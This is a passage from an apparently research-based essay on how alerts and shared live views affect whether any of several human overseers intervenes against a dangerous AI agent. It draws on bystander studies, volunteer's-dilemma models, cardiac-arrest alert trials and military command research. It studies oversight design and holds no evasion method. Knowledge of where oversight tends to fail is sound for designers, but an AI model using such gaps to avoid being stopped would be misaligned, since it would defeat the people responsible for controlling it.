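Yet on city streets, someone usually steps in. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (*Would I be Helped?*, 2019) analysed surveillance video of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%, so ten more would multiply the odds by about 2.6.

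On average, 16 bystanders were present at each conflict, and just under four of them (about 23%) intervened. Most bystanders did nothing, as the bystander effect predicts, but the victim still usually got help. If 16 people each had an independent 23% chance of intervening, someone would have stepped in more than 98% of the time. The actual rate was 91%, which is unsurprising because some conflicts drew small crowds or seemed too mild to need anyone to intervene.

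These conflicts differ from an AI incident in ways that favour intervention. Everyone on the street could see the fight and whether anybody had stepped in yet. Philpot and colleagues counted calming gestures, which take little effort, as well as holding an aggressor back. They also counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, presumably including some of their friends. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reviews video research which found that social ties predict who intervenes. None of the studies it describes found that danger does, and one found that danger had no bearing on whether bystanders intervened. This doesn't contradict Fischer and colleagues, because they measured how much less people help in company than alone, and street cameras rarely film a lone bystander for comparison.

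People who do intervene can still fail. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes strangers who intervened repeatedly while a police officer killed Floyd in front of them. They noticed the danger, understood it and took responsibility, but they had no authority over the police.

### The volunteer's dilemma

People can hold back even when they see the problem clearly, care about it and don't mind who is watching. Diekmann (1985) modelled this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. They all choose at the same time and can't talk to each other. For an overseer, c might be the lost work and the embarrassment of a false stop, and b the value to that overseer of preventing the harm.

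A person alone will always act, because b − c is greater than zero. In a group, each person would act if they were sure nobody else would, but would prefer that someone else did it. Suppose everyone acts with the same probability p. A person who acts gets b − c for certain, while one who holds back gets b only if at least one of the other n − 1 people acts, so holding back yields b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)] on average.

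If acting were worth more than holding back, everyone would act, and then nobody would need to. If holding back were worth more, nobody would act, and then each person would have a reason to. The game has a symmetric equilibrium, a pattern that nobody gains by departing from, only where the two are worth the same:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

Cancelling b from both sides and dividing by it leaves (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. Each person therefore holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Nobody acts if all n people hold back, so

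P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table gives the results for a cost that is a tenth of the benefit, and for one that is half of it.

| People | Each acts, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody acts, c/b = 0.1 | Each acts, c/b = 0.5 | Nobody acts, c/b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.8% | 1% | 50% |

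Going from two people to ten makes it almost eight times as likely that nobody acts, even though everyone in the model is sensible and wants the harm prevented. Holding back is worth as much on average as acting, so each person expects b − c, the same as they would get alone.

The chance that nobody acts never rises above c/b, the ratio of what an overseer loses by acting to the benefit of stopping the system, however large the group. Reducing that loss therefore helps more than changing the number of overseers. For example, if employers promised not to punish honest mistakes, and this cut the loss from a tenth of the benefit to a hundredth, a group of ten overseers would all hold back only 0.6% of the time.

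### When some people would never act

The model predicts individual behaviour better than it predicts whether the victim gets help. In the laboratory, people volunteer less often as groups grow, but more often than the equilibrium predicts. Larger groups have sometimes been more likely than small ones to have at least one volunteer, and in experiments with up to 300 people, behaviour hardly changed with group size.

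Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, adds people who would never act, even alone, because they would lose more by acting than they would gain. Suppose that only 30% of overseers are willing to act, and that they lose a tenth as much by acting as they gain if someone acts. One overseer picked at random and working alone acts 30% of the time. In a group of five, a willing overseer knows there is a 24% chance that the other four are all unwilling. That chance is high enough to make acting worthwhile, so every willing overseer acts, and there is an 83% chance that at least one person in the group does. If all five were willing, each would rely partly on the others and the group would act 94% of the time, while any one of them alone would always act.

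Campos-Mercade tested this with people who could pay €3 to make sure that another participant received €5. Those who paid when nobody else could were labelled willing. Participants then joined pools of six, made up mostly of willing or mostly of unwilling people, and learned which kind they were in. Willing people who had one partner paid 69% of the time in the unwilling pools but only 52% in the willing ones. When nobody else could pay, they did so about 85% of the time in either pool. So they paid less often among willing people because they expected somebody else to pay, not because they were less generous.

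When participants decided what to do if all six people in the pool were willing to help, the recipient was 18 percentage points more likely to get the money from one person than from two. When only one of the six was willing, two people did better than one by 19 points. Campos-Mercade then reanalysed Fischer and colleagues' data and could compare one person with a group in 80 studies. Help was more likely from the group in 48 of them and from the lone person in 32. A lone person tended to do better only where more than about 80% of people would help when alone. Campos-Mercade acknowledges that chance alone would produce some of this pattern, but the laboratory test avoids that problem and gave a similar figure of about 83%.

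The benefit of alerting several overseers therefore depends on who they are. If many of them lack the time, nerve or independence to stop a system, alerting several makes it more likely that at least one will. But a trained responder who would almost certainly act if alerted alone may become less reliable on learning that four equally good colleagues have the same alert.

### Unequal costs, a named person and waiting

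A security engineer who can revoke an agent's passwords in a minute can act more easily than an evaluator who must first find the right telephone number. Yet in the equilibrium where both act at random, the engineer acts less often. If the burden of acting is 0.1 of the benefit for the engineer and 0.5 for the evaluator, the engineer acts 50% of the time and the evaluator 90%, because each has to act just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and not acting.

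*Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* reports that when volunteering costs one member of a group less than the others, people settle on that member to do it. This is an equilibrium in which one person always acts and everyone else stays out. It requires everyone to expect the same person to act, and an obvious difference in cost can create that expectation without discussion.

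Naming one person to respond is a more direct solution. If everyone expects Priya to answer the alert, she can't leave it to anyone else, and in the model the risk that nobody acts disappears. In practice, she might not respond, for example because she is asleep. If that happened 5% of the time, relying on her alone would still be better than relying on ten equal overseers, where nobody acts 7.7% of the time, but worse than relying on two.

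Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff in 1984, and later Jeroen Weesie, studied versions of the dilemma in which people choose when to act and don't know how much the others would lose by acting. The person with the least to lose acts first, but only after a delay, and each person has more reason to wait when there are more people who might go first.

In an experiment at the University of Copenhagen, Campos-Mercade gave a "victim" 20 points. The victim lost one point per second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders chose in advance how long they would wait. Everyone knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so nobody could mistake the situation for harmless.

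| Bystanders | Average wait each chose | Victims who got help | Average time until help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 seconds | 75% | 5.6 seconds |
| 2 | 9.5 seconds | 93% | 4.2 seconds |
| 4 | 11.0 seconds | 98% | 3.2 seconds |

About 61% of lone bystanders helped at once, compared with 18% of those in pairs and 11% of those in fours. Clearly fewer victims got immediate help in the larger groups (34%) than with one bystander (61%). But victims were more likely to get help eventually when more bystanders could give it, because a quarter of the lone bystanders never helped. The differences in average waiting time, which counts a bystander who never helped as waiting the full 20 seconds, were too small to distinguish from chance.

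This resembles the seizure experiment, where five listeners were slow to start and then caught up. In a larger group, others can act if one person never does, but the group is slower to respond at first. Whether a larger group is better for overseeing an AI system depends on how soon the harm comes.

### What people know about each other's knowledge

So far, everyone in the game has known about the problem and known that the others know. That falls short of common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement over a loudspeaker creates common knowledge, but separate private messages don't, even if they contain the same words.

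*Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker, 2016) reports three experiments on how common knowledge affects helping. They are the closest test of broadcasting itself, because they varied what people knew about each other's knowledge while keeping the problem the same. As Pinker describes in Behavioral Scientist, internet users imagined being merchants in a market whose owner sometimes needed help with a chore. A merchant who volunteered gave up half a day's earnings, but if nobody volunteered, the owner fined everyone the whole day's earnings. The cost of volunteering was therefore half the fine it prevented (c/b = 0.5). In equilibrium, each merchant would volunteer 50% of the time in a group of two and 16% of the time in a group of five.

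Sometimes the owner asked for help over a loudspeaker. At other times a messenger told a merchant privately, and might add something about what the other merchants knew. The same logic applies to two overseers, an evaluator and a cloud provider, either of whom could stop a dangerous agent:

- The evaluator gets an alert and thinks that nobody else has it. The evaluator should act.
- The evaluator learns that the provider has the alert too, and that the provider thinks it is alone. The evaluator can hold back, because the provider will act.
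- The evaluator learns that the provider knows about the evaluator's alert, but that the provider doesn't realise the evaluator has found this out. The provider will expect the evaluator to act and will hold back, so the evaluator should act after all.

One more layer reverses the answer again, and the participants' choices followed this pattern. They tended to volunteer when they alone knew, hold back at the second level, volunteer at the third and hold back at the fourth. With the loudspeaker, the rate of volunteering was in between.

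Group size also mattered mainly when people had common knowledge. With the loudspeaker, they volunteered less in groups of five than in groups of two. When they had only private knowledge, or a few layers of knowledge about what the others knew, the number of merchants made little or no difference. The researchers conclude that strategic calculation, and not just a diluted sense of duty, can produce the bystander effect. However, the merchants were imaginary and nobody was in danger. Participants also made a single choice without being able to talk, whereas real overseers can call each other.

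An organisation could give each of five overseers a reason to act by alerting them separately and letting each believe that no one else knows. This would require deceiving them, and it would stop working once they compared notes. It would also produce too many interventions. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* notes that having more than one volunteer in such a dilemma is inefficient, and five people who separately shut down parts of a system could get in each other's way.

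Common knowledge makes people more likely to act when they have to act together. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, 2014) describes experiments about a butcher and a baker. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, there were 1,033 participants. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% of people risked cooperating when they knew of the favourable price only privately. About 50% did when both knew but lacked full common knowledge, and 85% did when a loudspeaker had announced the price.

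Suppose that a dangerous agent is running on two companies' computers, and that stopping it on one leaves it free to continue on the other. A company that acts alone pays c, in outages and angry customers, and gets nothing for it. It should act only if

P(the other company acts) × b > c

In the volunteer's dilemma, where one act is enough, a person should act only if

P(nobody else acts) × b > c

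Confidence that others will act therefore encourages people who need partners and discourages people who can do the job alone. If both companies must act, separate alerts may not be enough even when both receive them. The first company may doubt that the second has seen the alert, or worry that the second has the same doubt about the first. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, argue that after any finite number of layers of knowing what others know, one more layer might still change what each person should do. That makes shared knowledge prone to coordination failures in a way that common knowledge isn't.

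A broadcast settles those doubts if all recipients can see that the others received it. But when one person is enough to stop the system, the same broadcast gives each recipient a reason to wait for someone else, unless everyone also knows who is supposed to act. Alerting the whole group and naming one person to act keeps most of the benefit, because the others can still join in if stopping the system takes more than one person.

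But people sometimes misjudge whether something is common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos in which, for example, two security guards saw a coffee spill. In one version the guards were in plain view of each other, and in another each watched from behind a bookshelf. Participants judged whether a guard had good reason to believe a statement with 18 layers of "he knows that she knows". When the guards could see each other, 89.5% correctly said yes. When the guards were hidden, 17.5% still said yes, although neither guard knew the other had seen anything.

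An alert in a group channel that lists every member's name is like the guards in plain view, and separate emails are like the guards behind the bookshelves. But an overseer who gets one of those emails may assume that everyone else got it too, and wait for a colleague to act when that colleague doesn't know about the problem.

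## What happens when alerts and live views go to many people

Ambulance services, software companies and video platforms already show the same message or pictures to many people who could respond. Their records come from real conditions, where people may be busy or asleep when the message arrives. The most encouraging results and the best evidence both come from alerts to volunteers near a cardiac arrest.

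### Volunteers near a cardiac arrest

Irreversible brain damage speeds up about four minutes after a heart stops unless somebody starts chest compressions (CPR), according to Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues (2026) in *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Ambulances usually take longer than that, so several countries alert nearby volunteers.

Ringh and colleagues tested such alerts in a randomised trial in Stockholm, published in 2015. They recruited almost 10,000 volunteers trained in CPR, according to The SGEM's *Call Me Maybe for Bystander CPR* (2016), a review by emergency doctors. When a dispatcher suspected a cardiac arrest in the daytime, the researchers randomised whether volunteers within 500 metres were called to the scene. An ambulance went out either way.

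Of 305 patients in the group with alerts, 188 (62%) received CPR from a bystander before the emergency services arrived, compared with 172 of 360 (48%) in the group without. That is one more patient who received bystander CPR for every seven patients in the alert group. Survival at 30 days did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to detect a realistic difference.

Ringh and colleagues found that alerting many people brings more help than alerting nobody, but each volunteer might still have been less likely to go than if they alone had been alerted.

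Danish dispatchers use an app to alert up to 20 volunteers within 1.8 kilometres of a cardiac arrest, according to *Collaboration between emergency physicians and citizen responders in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest resuscitation*. Sciencenews.dk's *Volunteer responders improve the chances of bystander defibrillation* reports that about 30% accept, or six or seven people per alert, and that the number who accept rises linearly with the number alerted. In the volunteer's dilemma, the number of helpers barely grows with the group, so there is little sign here that volunteers leave the job to each other. The evidence is only moderately strong, because nobody chose the number of alerts at random, and volunteers who don't know how many others were alerted can't react to that number.

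At least one volunteer accepted in 92% of 1,877 Danish alerts, according to *Increased bystander intervention when volunteer responders attend out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*. If 20 people had each had an independent 30% chance of accepting, fewer than one alert in a thousand would have gone unanswered, instead of the actual 8%. Some alerts probably reached only a few people, and others may have come when the whole neighbourhood was asleep.

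### Whether the alerts save lives

Early studies suggested that alerting volunteers to cardiac arrests helps more patients survive. *Advancements in Public First Responder Programs for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a pooled analysis of three studies with 4,282 patients, in which 14.4% survived with volunteer alerts and 9.4% without. In an Australian study, *Smartphone-activated volunteer responders and survival*, patients were 37% more likely to survive if volunteers arrived before the ambulance. But most research on these systems is observational, and Pagnoni and colleagues warn that volunteers tend to arrive early in cases where patients already had a better chance of survival, for instance in dense cities.

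The HeartRunner trial in the Copenhagen region avoided that problem by randomising 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). Where volunteers were three to nine minutes away, alerting them raised the share of patients who got bystander CPR from 75% to 86%, and the share who got a defibrillator shock from 6% to 14%. But 13% of patients survived for 30 days with the alerts and 14% without, a difference well within chance. Patients with volunteers even closer did no better. Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, thinks the volunteers had little time to make a difference because ambulances arrived in about seven minutes.

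The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, though. Hansen (2026) describes a Danish registry study in which patients who received compressions from a bystander were more than twice as likely to survive. If CPR itself doubles a patient's chances, giving it to 86% of patients instead of 75% would raise survival from 14% to only about 15%, a difference that a trial of this size could easily miss. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* (Brooks, Tallon and colleagues, 2025) describes a North American trial of a similar app, which should show whether the increase in bystander resuscitation holds elsewhere.

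There is good randomised evidence that alerting many volunteers gets more people to act, but so far none that it saves lives. Sharing a view of an AI system with many overseers could get more of them to respond without reducing harm, if a competent team would have stopped the system a few minutes later anyway.

One person can also keep an alert from reaching anyone. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that dispatchers in the Copenhagen region sent the alert in only 57% of eligible cases. In the other cases, the number of willing volunteers made no difference because the dispatchers had not alerted them.

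Giving the volunteers different jobs has not clearly helped. In a Swedish trial called SAMBA, the app sent four out of five volunteers to fetch a defibrillator and the closest one straight to the patient, while in the comparison group it sent everyone straight to the patient. Penna, Magliocca and colleagues (2023) report in *One-Year Review in Cardiac Arrest* that volunteers attached a defibrillator to 13.2% of patients when they had different jobs and 9.5% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Many volunteers in the comparison group had fetched a defibrillator without being told to, which made the two groups more alike than the researchers intended.

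### Alerting everyone at once or in waves

Alerting every nearby volunteer gets someone to the patient soonest, but it also brings volunteers who aren't needed. If this happens often, they may start ignoring the alerts. Some services therefore alert volunteers in waves. New Zealand's ambulance service alerts the three nearest volunteers, then three more every minute until somebody accepts or ten minutes have passed.

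van den Berg, Henderson and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of phased alerting of community first responders for cardiac arrest*, compared 27 such policies on a computer. They had records of 29,307 real alerts in New Zealand. Volunteers accepted about 18% of them, though they later dropped out of some, and never saw 55%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three volunteers accepts is 44%, and for seven volunteers it is 75%.

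The simulation runs as follows:

1. It places 10, 30 or 100 volunteers at random within a kilometre of an imaginary patient.
2. It sends alerts according to the policy, and draws each volunteer's reply, and the delay before it, from the real records.
3. It works out how long each volunteer who accepts would take to get there, and keeps the earliest arrival.
4. It converts that time into the patient's chance of survival. An ambulance is assumed to arrive after 13 minutes if no volunteer gets there first.

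The last step uses a formula from earlier research. If CPR starts a minutes after the collapse and the ambulance arrives after b minutes, then

P(survival) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.04 + 0.3a + 0.14(b − a)))

(The equation as printed in the paper gives the chance of dying, which is 1 minus this.) A patient who waits 13 minutes for the ambulance has a 1.9% chance of surviving. If a volunteer starts CPR after 8 minutes, the chance is 4.1%. Multiplying the average chance by New Zealand's 5,141 cardiac arrests a year gives the number of survivors. These are the results with 30 volunteers nearby:

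| Policy | Alerts per patient | Volunteer arrives within 5 minutes | Survivors per year | Surplus arrivals per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert nobody | 0 | 0% | 98 | 0 |
| Alert the nearest volunteer | 1 | 13% | 124 | 0 |
| Three more every minute (current policy) | 9 | 35% | 189 | 0.58 |
| Alert seven and replace each refusal | 8.2 | 56% | 200 | 0.59 |
| Alert all 30 at once | 30 | 81% | 231 | 4.32 |

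Alerting seven volunteers immediately and replacing anyone who refuses saves 11 more lives a year than the current policy of sending alerts in waves, with slightly fewer alerts. The current policy sends nine alerts on average, six of them after a delay, when they are less useful. Alerting all 30 nearby volunteers saves another 31 lives, but more than four volunteers per patient arrive to find someone already there. With 100 volunteers nearby, that number would rise to almost 17.

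The choice therefore depends on how much it discourages volunteers when more of them arrive than are needed. Van den Berg and colleagues know of no study that has measured this, so they decline to recommend a single policy.

The model can't show whether people hold back in large groups, because each simulated volunteer accepts with the same probability whether two others have the alert or 99. It also counts every acceptance as an arrival, although only 1,776 of the 4,009 real volunteers who accepted and did not drop out reached the patient, so its estimates of lives saved are probably too high. The comparison between policies is more useful, and its lesson applies to any alert that people often miss. Waiting for one small group to reply before trying the next causes a delay that may matter more than the interruptions avoided. With only five overseers of an AI system, alerting them in stages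 would avoid few interruptions.

### Asking a team or a named engineer

At Meta, another engineer has to review each software change before it goes in. The author can ask particular people or a whole team to review it, and one person's approval is enough. So when the author asks a whole team, each member may expect a colleague to do the review.

Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested whether naming an individual reviewer helps. They randomly split 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. When an author in the first group asked only a team for a review, the request went to the team as usual. When an author in the second group did so, software added one named reviewer, picked at random from the three people it ranked as most suitable. The ranking depended mostly on how much time people had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and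 how many reviews they had been assigned.

Changes spent 11.6% less time waiting for or undergoing review when the request included a named person. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so they don't seem to have rushed. One engineer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other work, but the researchers found no significant delay to changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then adopted the method for all requests that went only to a team.

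This is a large experiment on people doing their real jobs, and it tested an arrangement that suits oversight, in which the whole team could still see the request and one person knew it was theirs. But the software picked the named reviewers because they were likely to know the author's work, and that familiarity may have made them respond faster. A comparison with a randomly chosen member of the team would have separated the effect of being named from the effect of familiarity.

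Another Meta experiment makes familiarity a less likely explanation. When Rigby and colleagues gave authors much better reviewer suggestions but assigned nobody, the time in review did not change significantly, so being named probably explains much of the 11.6%.

The gain is also modest. A change that would have spent ten hours in review would spend just under nine. Code review is routine work in which a short delay does little harm, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary delay than about whether anyone would respond to an emergency.

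### The Christchurch stream

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. According to the company's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the live video had fewer than 200 views, and no user reported it during the 17-minute broadcast. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, an anonymous message board.

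Judging by these figures, each of the up to 200 viewers was very unlikely to report the video. If 200 people had each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there would have been a less than 2% chance that nobody did. But we can't tell from the figures why viewers were so unlikely to report it, or whether the bystander effect was involved, with each person assuming that someone else had reported it. That would require knowing whether each viewer would have been more likely to report the video with fewer people watching.

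Other explanations are possible. Some viewers may have left after a few seconds or taken the video for a game. Others may have called the police, which Facebook's count of reports would not include. Some may have approved of the attack, since a post on 8chan had pointed people to the stream. Viewers like these could have failed to report the stream to Facebook even if each thought nobody else was watching.

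A single case also can't show whether the size of the audience mattered. Researchers would need to compare many violent streams with audiences of different sizes and account for who was watching. They would also have to include the streams that somebody reported in the first minute. Those rarely become famous, so a collection of notorious cases will make viewers' failure to report look more common than it is.

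Jared Holt, a reporter for the website Right Wing Watch, disputes Facebook's account that nobody reported the stream during the attack. He said he had reported it then, according to Business Insider. If he is right, his report came within the 17 minutes but got lost or waited too long at the company, and more viewers would not fix that. More viewers might help if Facebook is right that nobody who saw the danger reported it.

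### Which of these an AI alert resembles

Five features help explain why the same kind of broadcast works well in one place and badly in another.

| Feature | Cardiac arrest alert | Code review request | Christchurch stream | AI alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is clear | Mostly, because a dispatcher has judged it | No emergency | Unclear to some viewers, perhaps | Often not |
| Responders have training | Nearly all | Yes | No | Usually, but in different fields |
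| They know what to do | Yes | Yes | Partly | Depends on the overseer |
| Duplicate responses cost little | Yes, apart from fatigue | They cost engineers' time | Yes | Yes for warnings, no for shutdowns |
| They can see who has responded | At the scene | Yes, on the review page | No | Only if the software shows it |

The biggest difference is that a volunteer whose phone rings doesn't have to decide whether a stranger's heart has stopped, because a dispatcher has already made that judgment. The dispatcher is often wrong. *Dispatch of lay responders to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* reports that ambulance crews in the SAMBA trial treated only 32% of the suspected arrests, and CenterWatch's *The HeartRunner Trial* notes that the planners expected 40% of their alerts to be something other than a cardiac arrest. These errors are tolerable because a false alarm means little more for the volunteer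 than a run down the street.

An overseer who receives an AI alert usually has to judge for themselves whether to intervene. Five recipients may reach five different conclusions, and stopping the system by mistake can do far more harm than sending a responder on a wasted trip. A shared live view makes the decision harder still because, like the Christchurch stream and unlike the phone call in Stockholm, it contains no request to act.

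Most overseers of AI systems are professionals, so they are much better prepared to intervene than people who came across a video. But nearly all the CPR volunteers have learned the same simple procedure, whereas overseers differ in what they understand and what they can stop.

Duplicate responses do little harm when they are only warnings. If five overseers all telephone the developer, four of the calls waste a few minutes, but if each overseer shuts down a different part of the system, customers could lose five services. It therefore makes sense to give many people the job of raising concerns, and to be more careful about how many can order a shutdown alone.

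Visibility is the easiest of the five to add, since an alert can display the name of whoever has accepted it. But New Zealand's system stops alerting new volunteers as soon as one accepts, and fewer than half of those who accepted reached the patient. Some of the others may have turned back because help had already arrived. Overseers who see a colleague's name beside an alert could likewise relax while the agent keeps running, so they also need to see whether it has stopped.

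## Shared pictures in military and emergency command

Armed forces and emergency services have spent decades trying to give commanders in different places and agencies the same live view of a situation, called a common operating picture. It is usually a map. In a military headquarters, radars supply aircraft positions, trackers show where friendly vehicles are, and staff add reports from patrols. A flood map for fire, police and ambulance chiefs might show the water's edge, closed roads, shelters and the nearest free crews. Commanders with such a map should need fewer briefings and get in each other's way less often.

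*The Quest for Key Information* (Alberts and Vassiliou, 2015) describes what can happen without a shared picture. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans declared the city's convention centre a refuge, but the federal agencies that could have supplied it didn't learn this for two days. By then about 19,000 people were stranded there. After the Oslo bombing in 2011, a witness gave police a description of the likely bomber and his licence number. The officers took at least 20 minutes to pass this on, and it took two hours to reach the right people, by which time the bomber had begun shooting people on the island of Utøya.

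In both cases, someone had a small but vital fact that others lacked. A shared display would have helped, but only if someone had entered that fact.

### The case for networked forces

Supporters of network-centric warfare make a bolder claim. David Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein set out the idea in a 1999 book, and the American research institute RAND tested it in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). The argument has four steps:

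1. A well-connected force shares information better.
2. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone a shared awareness of the situation.
3. With that awareness, units can coordinate themselves without waiting for orders, and commanders can decide faster.
4. The force becomes much more effective as a result.

The third step matters most for oversight. It implies that people who see the same thing will work out among themselves who should do what, which the students who heard a seizure over an intercom failed to do.

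The strongest figures in favour of a shared picture come from air combat. In the mid-1990s, the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 practice sorties to compare F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot what the other aircraft have detected. Two to eight F-15s fought at least as many opponents, always with help from an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directs the fighters. By day, F-15s with only voice radio scored 3.10 simulated kills for each simulated loss, and F-15s with Link 16 scored 8.11. At night the figures were 3.62 and 9.40.

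Voice radio was a handicap because it conveyed aircraft positions too slowly. The AWACS crew could read out about three positions every ten seconds, and a position more than ten seconds old was of little use to pilots. Against four opponents, a pilot who relied on the radio would always have had at least one position that was out of date. Link 16 could send 128 positions a second and show them on a screen.

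The two sets of F-15s were otherwise the same, so the link almost certainly caused the improvement. It is less clear whether sharing the picture was the reason, because the link also gave pilots faster, more precise information and spared them from building a map in their heads. Pilots also invented new tactics. A wingman who would normally have guarded against surprise attacks could attack as well, which roughly doubled a pair's firepower. Some of this would have helped even a pilot who was the only one with the screen. To find out how much, the Air Force would have had to fly teams in which one pilot had the full picture and the rest had only radio.

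RAND also had no measurements of what the pilots knew or how they decided. It calculated their awareness with a computer model and relied on formal interviews with two pilots and conversations with four others to link awareness to better decisions.

Fighter pilots have also settled in advance most of the questions that cause trouble for a group of overseers. They belong to one command, have practised together, and know who leads and who follows. The trial is strong evidence that a fast shared picture helps a team like that, but it provides little evidence about people from five organisations who haven't yet agreed who is responsible for dealing with a problem.

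The evidence from ground forces is weaker. *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007), also from RAND, compares three units that served in northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. The 101st Airborne Division had few digital links, while two Stryker brigades had a full set of networked command systems. But the units served at different times against a changing insurgency, and the Stryker brigades were a new type of unit with their own armoured vehicles, so the network would be only one of several possible reasons for any difference in performance. The network also had faults. Army analysts complained that the first Stryker brigade's systems were slow, overheated and connected poorly with others, according to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005).

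Garstka was more enthusiastic about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that networking had improved the information available to commanders by a factor of 10 to 100. He also admitted that commanders could see their own side much better than the enemy, because the two pictures were on different networks. A display that accurately shows hundreds of friendly units can look complete when it isn't. Similarly, an overseer with excellent data on an AI agent's computing costs could overestimate how much they know about what the agent is doing.

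### Who sees what, and who decides

Laboratory experiments can keep the task the same while changing who sees what. Many have used ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players try to work out the who, what, where and when of a planned terrorist attack. Each player receives four of the 68 clues, and nobody can solve the game alone.

Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. In eight sessions, the players formed a hierarchy with an overall leader, four team leaders and twelve analysts. Each team could open only its own screen of posted clues, and only the overall leader could open all four. The other eight sessions had no leader, and every player could open every screen. In half the sessions of each kind, players also exchanged cards showing their best answer so far.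 In the hierarchy, they could send these only to their immediate superiors and subordinates.

| | Without cards | With cards |
|---|---|---|
| Open group, no leader | 36 minutes, 61% correct | 34 minutes, 75% correct |
| Hierarchy | 34 minutes, 60% correct | 49 minutes, 69% correct |

Overall, players in the open groups answered about nine minutes sooner than players in the hierarchies and were about as accurate. The whole difference in speed came from the sessions with cards. Without cards, the hierarchy was just as fast, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the open group was mostly PhD students and the hierarchy was mostly people with a special-operations or intelligence background.

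Two groups tried both arrangements, which allows a better comparison. One was about 14 minutes faster after switching from a hierarchy to an open group, and the other was about 22 minutes slower after switching from an open group to a hierarchy. The arrangement therefore probably mattered, at least when players had cards to exchange.

It's harder to say which part of the arrangement mattered, because the leader and the limits on who could send a card to whom disappeared when the screens opened to everyone. The rewards also changed, because most players in the hierarchy could earn individual recognition only if their leader solved the plot first. The results are also less certain than the statistics suggest. Leweling and Nissen treated 210 answers as independent, although most people played several times and players in the same session influenced each other.

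The cards seem to have been useful. Players who exchanged conclusions as well as clues got 72% of the plot right, compared with 61% for those who exchanged only clues, though again these were different people. Overseers have more to gain from hearing each other's conclusions when they know different things. In ELICIT each player starts with different clues, so another player's conclusion can carry information that isn't on the screen. In contrast, the ten overseers who copied the first two verdicts in the earlier example were all looking at the same alert.

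Human players also behave unpredictably, and *N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT* (Manso, 2012) reports that this made it difficult to set up exactly the organisation that researchers wanted to test. Alberts and Vassiliou used simulated players instead. They tested all 64 combinations of four command structures, four sets of sharing rules and four tasks. The tasks differed in how many of the important clues first reached the teams that needed them.

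The strict hierarchy succeeded only when every important clue started in the right place, and no change to the sharing rules let it complete a harder task. A more collaborative hierarchy could manage every task except the hardest, in which more than half of the clues started in the wrong place. These results depend on how the programmers made the players behave, and Alberts, a founder of network-centric warfare, is not a neutral judge of networking. Yet even he found that telling people to share more didn't make up for the wrong organisational structure.

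### One display, several readings

The people sharing a map in an emergency belong to different professions, which is a problem fighter pilots mostly don't have. Suppose a chemical warehouse is on fire and everyone can see the same plume of smoke. The fire chief looks for a safe way in, the police commander for streets to close, and the ambulance chief for a place upwind where patients can gather. Even if the map is accurate, all three can have different ideas of what is about to happen.

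Jeroen Wolbers and Kees Boersma studied Dutch emergency exercises for *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking* (2013). They criticised the habit of treating the picture as a warehouse from which everyone takes the same facts. Commanders had to discuss what a piece of information meant for each service before they could act on it together. Kristine Steen-Tveit and Bjørn Erik Munkvold drew a similar distinction in *From common operational picture to common situational understanding* (2021), based on the views of Norwegian emergency workers. Exercises and interviews can show that people read a display differently, and why, but not how often this leads to a worse response.

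In their theory of distributed situation awareness, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues argue that knowledge of a situation belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, with each person holding the part their job requires. A good team needs its members' knowledge to be compatible, and giving them all identical knowledge may waste their attention. On this view, a display should be judged by whether each fact reaches the person who needs it in time.

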